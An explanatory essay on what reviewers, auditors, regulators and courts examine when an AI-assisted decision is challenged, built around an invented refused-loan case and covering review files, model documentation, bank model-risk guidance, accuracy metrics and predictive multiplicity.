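# What Auditors and Reviewers Examine When an AI Decision Is Challenged

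## How AI decisions are challenged and who reviews them

Organisations use AI systems to decide, or to help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or continued access to a work platform. Some of the people affected dispute the result, and then somebody has to look at the decision again. That reviewer may be an appeals officer inside the organisation, an outside auditor, a regulator or a court. The organisation that used the system is the *deployer*, and the one that built it is the *developer*. (They can be the same company, but a bank may well buy its scoring model from somebody else.)

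A deployer usually knows how often its system is right, how it performed on tests, and which inputs matter most. A person who receives a refusal letter wants to know why she was refused and whether the refusal was a mistake. Reviews can go wrong because the deployer answers her question with evidence about the system as a whole rather than about her case.

### The chain behind a decision

A lender would like to know whether an applicant will repay. It can't know that in advance, so it works from things it can record. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set the procedure out as a chain. The lender records some features of the applicant, such as income, debts and payment history. A model trained on past cases turns those features into an estimated probability. The lender compares the estimate with a threshold, the score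 at which the outcome changes, and the outcome follows mechanically. In symbols, the decision is

$$\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = 1 \text{ if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where 1 means that the applicant gets the loan, $\tilde{x}$ stands for her features as the lender has them on file, $\hat{p}$ for the model's estimate of the chance that she repays, and $\tau$ for the threshold.

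The tilde on $x$ means that the file may not match the person, because applicants make mistakes, databases hold outdated entries, and a court record can belong to someone else with the same name. The hat on $p$ means that the model only estimates a probability that nobody can look up. The file can therefore be wrong while the model is fine, and vice versa. The threshold sets how many good borrowers the lender will turn away to avoid bad ones, and Freiesleben and colleagues treat it as an ethical choice. People can argue about it, but they can't prove it wrong with a document such as a payslip.

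*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses the term "automated decision-making" both for systems that make decisions themselves and for systems that produce information a human uses to decide. European law has tended to separate the two. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies stricter rules to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A deployer can't necessarily avoid those rules by having a person sign off at the end. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) recounts a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA, under which an outside agency's score falls under the rules if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An employee who sees a score over the limit and simply clicks "confirm" has not checked the decision.

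Cobbe and colleagues also extend the chain at both ends, from the commissioning of the system to the effects of its decisions and any later investigation. They do this because problems often start outside the model, in what people use it for or what they assumed when they set it up.

### A refused loan

Take an invented lender. It scores 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 would default if they got a loan. It refuses anyone with an estimated chance of default above 20% (in the terms of the formula, it wants a chance of repayment of at least 80%). That rule turns away 1,500 people, and the full count looks like this:

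| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 700 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Approved | 300 | 8,200 | 8,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

No real lender could fill in the top row, because people who don't get a loan can neither repay it nor default on it. In an invented case, the writer can choose the numbers.

One of the 1,500 is a woman who scored 23%. Before the scoring model ran, a language model read her payslip and entered her monthly income as 2,100, which was her pay for half a month. With the correct figure of 4,200, she would score 12%, well within the limit.

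The only error was one number in one field, and it was there before the scoring model ran. The model gave the score that it gives to someone with her record and an income of 2,100, and the lender applied its threshold correctly. The test for every kind of evidence that the lender's team might bring to a review, from accuracy figures to prompts, is therefore whether it reveals this error.

### Where a challenge can go

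The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) builds on that definition, which is useful here because the forums that review AI decisions differ so much in what they can judge.

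A decision can first be reviewed inside the organisation that deployed the AI system. An underwriter who finds a figure odd can escalate the case to a senior colleague before anyone complains. After a refusal, the applicant can ask for a review. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, as published by the Council of the EU, gives her a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. She can ask for an explanation, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023), but the right may not exist everywhere yet. In October, the European Commission gave Spain two months to adapt its law, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026).

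The internal reviewer has the most direct power over the case. In an afternoon, she can pull the payslip, correct the income, run the model again and grant the loan. She can also just check that the score of 23 is above 20 and uphold the refusal. Her decision depends largely on the information she has and what the applicant knows to point out. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells deployers to give people a contact for the review and to say how long it will take and what the reviewer will consider. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's planned rules in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough, because the person must also be able to identify the grounds for the decision and investigate what may be wrong with them.

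If the lender refuses to change its decision, the applicant can try a complaints body outside it. The directive requires lenders to tell consumers about out-of-court complaint and redress schemes, whose powers vary by country. It also requires complaint procedures for people who want to challenge what a credit database holds about them. Those procedures would not help this applicant, because the wrong number is in the lender's own application file and the database may be accurate.

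The ICO describes external auditors as people charged with monitoring or overseeing how an organisation builds and runs the system. They usually produce a report with findings and recommendations, which the deployer may or may not act on. An auditor who draws 100 of the 10,000 files at random has a one in a hundred chance of drawing hers. But if the language model makes the same mistake with every half-month payslip, an auditor could find the pattern without seeing her file and get the mistake fixed for people who never complained.

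Individual complaints can lead a regulator to punish a company's general practice without reversing the decisions people complained about. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about 825 million euros for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without properly informing the drivers or providing adequate human review. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered Uber's practices from 2018 to 2022. The official notice from the EDPB (the board of Europe's data protection regulators), *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, describes the decision as an administrative fine, which doesn't in itself restore any driver's account. Uber said it would appeal. European regulators can also order a company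 to correct an individual's data, but a driver who lost work in 2018 waited about eight years for this result.

Courts can make the final decision, but it is hard to get a court to examine the right thing. According to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017), American law generally requires the complaining party to allege some mistake or wrongdoing before the other side owes an explanation. The paper lists three grounds for suspicion: doubtful inputs, an outcome that makes no sense, or a decision-maker with reason to behave badly. The loan applicant can point only to the odd outcome. She knows that she earns 4,200 but not that the lender recorded 2,100, so she can't yet make the allegation that would win her case.

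Even a court that takes the case may not decide whether she should have the loan. The clearest examples come from the review of public bodies. Brandes explains that an American court judges an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and treats reasons supplied afterwards with suspicion. If the explanation is too thin to review, the remedy is to get a fuller one from the agency. The EU's Court of Justice likewise treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. A private lender would face other kinds of claim, for example under consumer, data protection or discrimination law, but the distinction still matters because someone can successfully challenge the reasons without getting the outcome they wanted.

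### What exactly is in dispute

Whether a system works well enough in general, why a particular case went as it did, and whether the outcome was right are separate questions. Doshi-Velez and Kortz point out that one can explain how gravity works, or how to bake a cake, without mentioning any particular falling object or cake. People who ask for an explanation of a decision, however, normally want to hear about that particular decision. The ICO's guidance similarly distinguishes *process-based* explanations, which show that an organisation designed and ran its system responsibly, from *outcome-based* ones, which clarify the result in a specific case.

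An AI system can perform well overall and still handle a particular case badly. Correcting the applicant's income would move one person from the top row of the table to the row below, but it would not visibly change any figure computed over 10,000 cases.

Knowing why the lender refused her doesn't settle whether the refusal was right, partly because "right" has two meanings here. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision *normatively correct* if it matches what the lender cares about, which is whether this person would repay. They call it *epistemically correct* if it matches what her true features warrant, given the true probabilities and the lender's chosen threshold. If 12% is a sound estimate of the default risk for someone with her real income, the refusal was epistemically incorrect. Nobody can say whether it was normatively incorrect, since about 12 in every 100 such people default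 and she might have been one of them.

This helps her because she only has to show that the lender's own rule, applied to her real income, leads to approval. She doesn't have to prove that she would have repaid, which is impossible. The 800 people who would have repaid but were refused are in a weaker position. Each of those refusals was normatively incorrect, but many of them may contain no error that a reviewer could correct. If a lender uses accurate data and soundly estimates a man's risk of default at 30%, then seven in ten people like him would repay, and he may well be one of them. The refusal still follows from the lender's rule, so his objection is really to the threshold.

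Freiesleben and colleagues also separate *contesting* a decision from seeking *recourse*. A person seeking recourse takes the decision as valid and asks what they could change to get a better one next time, while a person contesting it suspects that it is wrong. Deployers can easily offer recourse to someone who needs to contest. "Increase your income and apply again" is sensible advice to an applicant who earns 2,100 a month, but it doesn't help an applicant who was assessed on that figure and already earns twice as much.

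### Explanation and justification

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites a distinction between an explanation, which describes how a system arrived at its prediction, and a justification, which gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes that a justification need not describe the actual decision-making process at all.

Górski thinks that people who dispute a credit decision need its justification, and that technical explanations, such as weights and formulas, mostly serve developers. The argument rests on an analogy with courts. People expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not a description of her brain activity. A lender that buys a score from an outside provider resembles a court that hears an expert witness. Even if judges nearly always follow their experts, a judgment can't consist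 only of the expert's conclusion.

Górski is surely right that a table of weights would do little for the applicant. But if a justification doesn't have to reflect how the decision was made, it can mislead. *Explaining Explanations in AI* warns that a deployer can offer a rational-seeming basis for an otherwise unjustifiable decision to discourage the recipient from contesting it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats the explanation as part of the justification, so whoever defends a decision has to say what led to it and then why that was right. This seems safer for a reviewer, and Górski's fuller account, which asks for the facts of the case as well as the legal and contractual provisions, comes close to it.

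The loan shows why the facts have to be included. The lender could truthfully explain that a low recorded income helped push the score to 23%, above the 20% limit. It could also justify the limit, because lending to people who probably can't repay harms both them and the lender, and it applied the same limit to everybody. Both statements rely on the recorded income of 2,100, but neither shows whether that figure is correct. The consumer credit directive requires lenders to assess people on accurate, appropriately verified information, so the justification fails because the income figure was wrong, even though the justification never mentions it. If the refusal letter had included the line "monthly income: 2,100, from your payslip", the applicant could have found the mistake herself.

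## What teams prepare for a review

Suppose the applicant asks for a review without ever seeing that line. The lender's team has to put together a *review file*, the documents and data it hands to the reviewer. It can do this quickly because most of the documents already exist. Review files usually draw on ten kinds of item.

| Item | Who makes it | When | For whom | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
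| Validation report | Validation staff or an outside firm | Usually before first use, then at intervals | Risk managers, bank examiners | Does the model perform as expected, and what are its limits? |
| Benchmark table | The developer | Before release | Buyers, other developers | How does the model compare with others on fixed tasks? |
| Confidence score | The system | With each output | Staff handling the case | How likely is this output to be right, or this event to happen? |
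| Feature-importance chart | Data scientists | During development, or after a decision | Developers, sometimes the applicant | Which inputs contributed most to the output? |
| Prompt and configuration | Engineers at the deployer or its supplier | Before launch and at each change | Engineers who maintain the system | Which instructions and settings did the language model have? |
| Model card | The developer | At release | Practitioners, buyers, regulators | What is the model for, and how well does it work for different groups? |
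| Data documentation | Whoever assembled the dataset | When the dataset is ready | People who train or test models on it | Where did the data come from, and what is it fit for? |
| Impact assessment | The deployer's compliance staff | Before launch | Management, regulators | Whom could this use of the system harm? |
| Test and approval records | The project team and the managers who sign off | Before launch and after major changes | Internal auditors, examiners | Who approved the system, and on what evidence? |
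| Logs | Software, automatically | While the system runs | Engineers | What did the system do, and when? |

Seven of the ten items normally exist before the applicant fills in a form. The exceptions are the confidence score, the logs and the feature-importance chart, if somebody draws one for her case. The other seven describe the system, and people wrote them to persuade a manager to approve it or a customer to buy it. A team has to defend a system before launch, but most individual decisions are never challenged, so the general documents are what the team has ready when a complaint arrives.

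The payslip isn't on the list. It's in the customer's file, and a team that sees its job as documenting an AI system may not think to fetch it. The logs could hold both the 2,100 figure and a copy of the document it came from, but only if an engineer set them up to record both.

### Model cards, datasheets and internal audits

Several of these formats are recent and come from a small group of researchers. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows an idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset covers its purpose, contents, collection process and recommended uses, to help the people who make datasets communicate with the people who use them. For a lender, the dataset would be a collection of past borrowers. The refused applicant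 isn't in it, so even a flawless datasheet wouldn't show whether the applicant's payslip was misread.

The model card does the same job for a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its main novelty was breaking down test results by group and by combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, the paper cites a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired women as secretaries and Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white, and the Black factory workers were men.

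This breakdown can show that a model fails one group much more often than another, but it consists of averages, so it can't establish what happened to one member of the group. The list of out-of-scope uses is the part of a model card that would help the loan applicant most. Mitchell and colleagues modelled it on the warning labels on food and toys, and one of their examples is a warning not to use a model on very short texts. A card for the language model that reads payslips could carry the warning "not for payslips that cover part of a month".

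The applicant might never read the model card, although Mitchell and colleagues name affected people among its intended readers and suggest that they could use a card "to pursue remedies". *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that such documentation serves practitioners and regulators better than the people whom a model affects. The concern seems fair here. The applicant could learn from a card which version the lender used, where to send questions and perhaps the threshold. A warning about part-month payslips would also give her a reason for suspicion, which she now lacks. But she would have to know that a language model had processed her payslip, and she would still not know what it had entered.

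*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which shares five authors with the model card paper, describes an audit that an organisation's own staff conduct while they develop a system. The documents produced at each stage, including model cards and datasheets, together make up the audit report. The audit aims to catch harm before launch, when it is easiest to prevent. Even a thorough audit of this kind can therefore end before the system handles any real applicants.

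These formats have since proved a poor fit for general-purpose language models. *EvalCards* (2025) finds that the model card's original guidance centres on older kinds of machine learning and has no dedicated section for safety evaluations. It proposes a new format that gathers a model's evaluation results. It also finds another existing format unsuitable for reporting one model's performance, because that format documents an AI service, which may combine several models. For someone contesting a decision, documentation of the whole service is more useful. The refusal came from a service that combined a payslip reader, a scoring model and a threshold, and separate documents for each part could easily miss a fault in how they worked together.

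*Evaluation Cards* (2026) partly meets the needs of different audiences by presenting its information differently to each, but the information is still about how models perform on tests.

### Bank guidance after SR 11-7

Validation reports in lending have a longer history in bank supervision. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, so a review file that cites SR 11-7 as the current standard is out of date.

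The new guidance divides validation into three parts. Validators examine whether the model's design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. They compare its outputs with what later happened. They also monitor whether it still performs as expected as customers, products and markets change. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use the model sooner if it limits or closely monitors it until validation is finished. Internal auditors check that the bank does this work rigorously, and generally don't repeat it themselves.

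The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. These experts challenge the model rather than the decision about a particular applicant, and their concern is the bank's exposure. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a bank can measure a model's exposure by the size of the portfolio it affects. Turning away one good borrower costs the bank some interest, but a risk calculation of this sort has no obvious place to record that she may have lost a home.

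If the invented lender were a large American bank, SR 26-2 would cover its scoring model, which worked, but not the language model that misread the payslip. The guidance applies to statistical models and AI, except for generative AI and agentic AI (AI that can take actions by itself), which it excludes as too new and fast-changing. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them. A careful validator might still find the problem, because testing under the guidance can include a critical look at the quality of a model's inputs, and tracing the income field to its source would lead to the payslip reader. Banks also remain responsible for choosing suitable controls for the excluded tools. But a validation report could follow SR 26-2 closely and never mention the component that caused the refusal.

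The guidance is also not binding. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if the bank breaks the law or operates unsafely. The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

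The OCC filled part of the gap in November. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework for examiners that covers ordinary bank uses of AI and takes the term in its title from a recent executive order. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and the uses it covers include credit decisions. It ranks risk by the possible consequences of a failure, the system's agency and the degree of human oversight, more than by technical sophistication. This helps in a case like the applicant's, because a tool that copies numbers off payslips looks like clerical software even when a decision about the applicant depends on those numbers.

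According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document, before launch and after any material change, what a system is for, what data it can reach, what it may do and when a human must step in. Data controls may extend to new data that the system creates, for example in its outputs. The 2,100 is an example of such data, since neither the applicant nor her employer wrote it down as a monthly income. Monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance. However, almost every provision contains the word "may", and the framework creates no new requirements.

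*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks.

### What auditors ask for

Outside banking, the word "audit" has no agreed meaning. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* suggests asking of any audit who conducted it, what they examined, why, and by which standard. The standard distinguishes an audit from an assessment, which measures a firm only against its own goals. The report cites a privacy assessment that Google submitted under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times in the same period. A reviewer who finds an "independent assessment"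 in the file should therefore look for the standard before considering the result.

Published frameworks supply standards for these reviews. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, groups the questions in its 2021 framework under governance, data, performance and monitoring. The Netherlands Court of Audit's framework also covers privacy and general IT controls, such as limits on who can access and change the system. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, has a framework for auditors who examine how management governs AI within their own organisations. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies and processes it uses to run its AI. The standard's controls include impact assessments and event logs.

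These frameworks put more weight than the usual review file does on who is responsible and on what happens after launch. A team that prepared for them would have better logs and a named person to answer questions, both of which would help the applicant. But a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system, so it would not be a finding about the decision to refuse her.

An auditor and a case reviewer would examine the loan differently. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) describes a hypothetical insurer that sets premiums with AI and receives complaints about high prices in some neighbourhoods. The auditor writes a set of test applications, partly guided by the complaints, and finds that people in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes. With access to the insurer's systems, she traces the difference to old data from a time when many young drivers lived there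 and reported more accidents. She draws up a plan to fix the problem, later audits check that the insurer complies, and premiums begin to fall.

This is about as well as an audit can go, yet the example includes no refund for anyone who had already overpaid. Somebody would have to recalculate the old policies to work out those refunds. Audits and case reviews would divide the work in the same way at the lender. An auditor could feed the payslip reader 200 half-month payslips with known salaries and count the wrong entries. If 60 came out wrong, the lender would have good reason to recheck every refusal that relied on such a payslip, but the count alone wouldn't establish that the applicant's payslip was misread. A case reviewer who opened her payslip would know within minutes, but might never wonder whether anyone else had the same problem.

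### What teams keep and what auditors can't get

So far this section has described files as their designers intended them, but real ones have gaps. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), by Liang and colleagues, examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. The sections they most often left empty were environmental impact, evaluation and limitations, and a warning about payslips would go in the last of these. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) likewise found a substantial gap between the original proposal for model cards and the cards that developers publish. These are public cards, many of them for hobby or research models, so a bank's internal documents may well be more complete.

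In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies, and only three met all of its basic requirements. The sample was small and the court chose it, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for government algorithms in general.

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, draw on earlier research to explain why reviewers often lack the documentation they need. Developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. Rules about what to record are vaguer than in fields such as healthcare, and many organisations lack effective logging. Even a well-documented internal audit may be of little use to outsiders, because companies rarely share the results.

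A team can have a complete set of governance documents and still be unable to reconstruct a decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four types of system by how fully a deployer can fill in a standard set of evidence about a decision. The evidence can be complete for systems of fixed rules, partial for systems that mix rules with machine learning, and very limited for conventional machine learning. The scheme doesn't work for AI agents, because the decision and the evidence are spread over many steps and it is unclear who is responsible. The comparison is analytical and doesn't measure how real deployers perform, but it gives a reviewer some idea of where to expect gaps in the evidence.

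Outside auditors also have trouble getting access to the systems they examine. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) surveyed 152 people in or near the field and interviewed ten industry leaders. Farley and Lansang quote one auditor from that work, who scraped data from websites and thought the biggest barrier was "probably legal". The worry was that breaking a site's terms of service could be a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and it persisted after court decisions narrowed the law.

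Sometimes the deployer doesn't have the material. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank that buys a model may never receive its code, data or methodology, because the vendor treats them as proprietary. The applicant's case doesn't depend on the inner workings of the lender's payslip reader, since the lender already holds both the payslip and the number that the reader entered. A reviewer who asked for the inner workings anyway could spend months on the request.

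## What accuracy metrics say about a single decision

The lender's team can report how often its decisions turn out right without anyone's source code. That figure is probably on the first page of the validation report, and the team will probably put it first in the review file too. The applicant is asking about a single decision, but the figure is an *aggregate metric*, computed over many cases.

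### Counting the lender's mistakes

If a refusal counts as a prediction of default, the usual metrics are all calculated from the four groups in the lender's table: 700 refused applicants who would have defaulted, 800 refused applicants who would have repaid, 300 approved applicants who default and 8,200 approved applicants who repay.

| Metric | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
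| Accuracy | What share of all applicants did the lender classify correctly? | (700 + 8,200) / 10,000 | 89% |
| Precision | What share of the people refused would have defaulted? | 700 / 1,500 | 47% |
| Recall | What share of the people who would default did the lender refuse? | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| False positive rate | What share of the people who would repay did the lender refuse? | 800 / 9,000 | 9% |

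Because nine in ten applicants repay, a lender that approved everyone without using a model would be 90% accurate, which is higher than the model's 89%.

The model is still worth having, even though it is less accurate than approving everyone. Accuracy gives equal weight to a default and a lost good customer, but a default costs the lender more. A 20% limit on default risk makes sense for a lender that thinks a default costs four times as much as turning away a good borrower, because at that level of risk there are four good loans for every bad one. If a lost customer costs one unit, approving everyone costs 4,000 units (1,000 defaults at four each). Using the model costs half as much, 2,000 units (300 defaults at four each, plus 800 lost customers at one each).

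The same arithmetic can make a poor system look accurate. RisCanvi is a tool that has helped prison staff in Catalonia assess the risk of reoffending since 2009. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested it on 1,881 people released in 2019, and its predictions were correct for 71.5% of them. But only 29% reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 71%. RisCanvi missed 84% of those who reoffended. A replacement that outside auditors had recommended was less accurate, at 64%, but missed only 12%. It also wrongly flagged 47% of the people who stayed out of prison, compared with 5% for RisCanvi. Anyone choosing between the two has to decide which kind of mistake is worse, and the accuracy figures don't measure that.

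A reviewer should also check what each percentage is a percentage of. The 800 good borrowers the lender refused are 9% of all good borrowers and 53% of everyone it refused, so the lender can truthfully cite the first figure and the applicant's adviser the second.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

No real lender could fill in the top row of the table, so none could produce most of these figures. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) points out that developers can't know how accurate a model is over all possible loan applicants and have to estimate it from the data they have. The invented lender would see 300 defaults among the 8,500 people it approved, a rate of 3.5%, but would have no outcomes for the other 1,500.

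If none of the 1,500 would have defaulted, the lender's accuracy is 82%, and if all of them would have, it is 97%. The lender's own records are consistent with any accuracy in that range and any precision from zero to 100%.

When a validation report gives an accuracy of 89%, the reviewer should ask whose outcomes went into it. The outcomes may come from past borrowers, who all passed some earlier screening and may not resemble the people refused today. The lender may also have filled in outcomes for refused applicants by assumption, for instance from how they later behaved with other lenders. A lender can measure these outcomes directly by lending to a random sample of the people the rule would refuse. In the invented case, about 70 of every 150 such loans would go bad, so a lender might prefer to rely on assumptions.

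The problem is milder when outcomes are only delayed. Everybody in Singh and Castillo's data had left prison, so their outcomes would eventually be known. But RisCanvi's definition of reoffending covers the five years after release, so nobody could count a person released in 2019 as a non-reoffender until 2024. A borrower can likewise take years to default, and by then the lender may have replaced the model used to approve the loan.

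### From 10,000 applicants to one

Suppose the lender had the full table. The applicant would like to know whether her refusal was one of the 800 mistakes, but the estimated chance that she would repay depends on which group is used. It is 90% for all applicants and 53% for those refused. It is 77% for people who score 23%, provided the scores are calibrated (that is, about 23% of people with that score default). It is 88% for people with her record and her actual income.

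All four percentages are correct for some group, but none of them shows whether this woman would have repaid. The 88% is the most relevant to her because it is the only one based on her real income as well as the rest of her record, but nobody can tell that she belongs in that group without opening the payslip.

An average also cannot explain why the lender refused her, because accuracy is calculated only from decisions and outcomes. Black, Raghavan and Barocas cite an example of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everybody, although one model's predictions were explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments. Every metric in the table above would be the same for both.

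Correcting the data-entry mistake in her income would turn the refusal into an approval. If she then repaid, the lender's accuracy would rise from 89% to 89.01%. If she defaulted, which has a 12% chance of happening, accuracy would fall to 88.99% even though the lender had corrected a mistake.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The team might fall back on a more modest defence. Perhaps nobody can be sure about an individual, but this is the most accurate model anyone could build, so its answer is the best one available. That works only if there is a single best model. Often there are many, and they give different answers for the same person, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. (It is part of what the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Kurosawa film in which several people give incompatible accounts of one crime.)

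*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example of how equally accurate models can misjudge different people. There are 100 people and two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination. The outcome is positive for those who have exactly one of the features. A linear model, which adds up weighted features and applies a cut-off, can get at most 75 people right. There are four ways to do this, each wrong about a different 25 people. Every person is misjudged by exactly one of these four equally accurate models, so the choice of model determines who is misjudged.

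How far can two models disagree? If each is wrong about 11% of people, like the lender's, and their mistakes never overlap, they differ on 22%, or 2,200 of the 10,000 applicants. That is the ceiling. To see how close real problems come to it, Marx and colleagues defined two measures. They start from the most accurate model, $h_0$, and consider the set $S_\epsilon$ of all rivals whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher:

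$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h \in S_\epsilon}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)].$$

Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different answer from at least one rival model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose answers would change if the deployer switched to a single rival.

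They computed both measures for linear models on eight American datasets about reoffending and missed court dates, counting competing models with up to one percentage point more error. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On one dataset drawn from records of COMPAS, a well-known risk tool, ambiguity was 44%, and switching to a single competing model could change 17% of the predictions. Ambiguity also differed by race. In a related dataset on violent crime, competing models gave conflicting predictions for 73% of African-American defendants and 37% of white defendants.

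These figures are worst cases, because the method searches for the competing model that disagrees most, and the models were already wrong about a third of the time. But a less thorough search can underestimate the disagreement. Fitting 1,100 ordinary regression models to the same COMPAS data gave an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%. A team that retrains its model a few times and finds little disagreement may therefore have missed much of it.

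In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained neural networks on the same data in the same way, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a network's starting point. They compared 24 networks at a time. On a dataset of German credit applicants, at least two networks disagreed for 57% of the people in the test set. On a larger Taiwanese dataset, the figure was 8%. Removing one person from the training data instead of changing the seed produced disagreement for 26% and 3%, respectively. The German dataset has only 800 records, and the researchers treat it as an outlier. For a lender with plenty of data, something like the Taiwanese figure seems a better guess, which would be about 800 of every 10,000 applicants.

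Recent evidence is more reassuring. Singh and Castillo built 78 models of reoffending with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, even though they weighted the inputs differently. The models disagreed mostly about people close to the cut-off. The researchers suggest that agreement was high partly because they had excluded models that broke certain rules, such as any in which progress in rehabilitation raised a person's predicted risk. A lender could impose similar rules on its own models.

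Disagreement between models also matters less when people make the decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one to ten for each applicant, produced by one of two similarly accurate models chosen at random. The models gave different scores to over 70% of applicants, but on average, seeing the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to the chance of admission. The officers read essays and references, and the university applied no cut-off. The lender does apply one, so a difference of a few points between models can directly change the outcome.

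The maximum rate at which two models can disagree falls as their errors become rarer. But Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue that developers often gain accuracy by using more complex models, which are more sensitive to arbitrary choices in training, so two highly accurate models can conflict more often than two simpler, less accurate ones. A team has to measure whether this happens in a given case.

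Multiplicity even has some benefit, because someone refused by one lender can try another that uses a different model. If every lender used the same model, they would all refuse her.

### Twelve models against eight

Suppose the applicant's file is right and she did earn 2,100 a month. At 23% she is close to the limit, where Singh and Castillo found most of the conflict. The team retrains its model until it has 20 versions, each about 89% accurate. Twelve refuse her and eight approve her.

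Freiesleben and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from a split like this. Either approval or refusal is the epistemically correct decision, the one that her true features warrant. If approval is correct, the 12 models that refuse are wrong, which is 60% of them. If refusal is correct, the eight that approve are wrong, which is 40%. Nobody needs to know which it is to conclude that at least 40% are wrong:

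$$P(\hat{d}(x) \neq d(x)) \;\geq\; \min\{P(\hat{d}(x)=1),\; P(\hat{d}(x)=0)\} \approx \min\{8/20,\; 12/20\} = 40\%.$$

Here $d(x)$ is the correct decision, and $\hat{d}(x)$ is the decision of a model drawn at random from the lender's model-building process. That process produces correct decisions for 89% of applicants, but in her case it produces the wrong decision at least 40% of the time.

The result depends on several assumptions. Her recorded features must be correct. The model in use must be a random draw from the same process as the others, with no good reason to think it is better. The team must also sample the 20 versions at random and without looking at her case, since otherwise either side could choose versions that favor it. Even then, the sample is small, so if eight of the 20 approve, the true share of approving models could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly two thirds.

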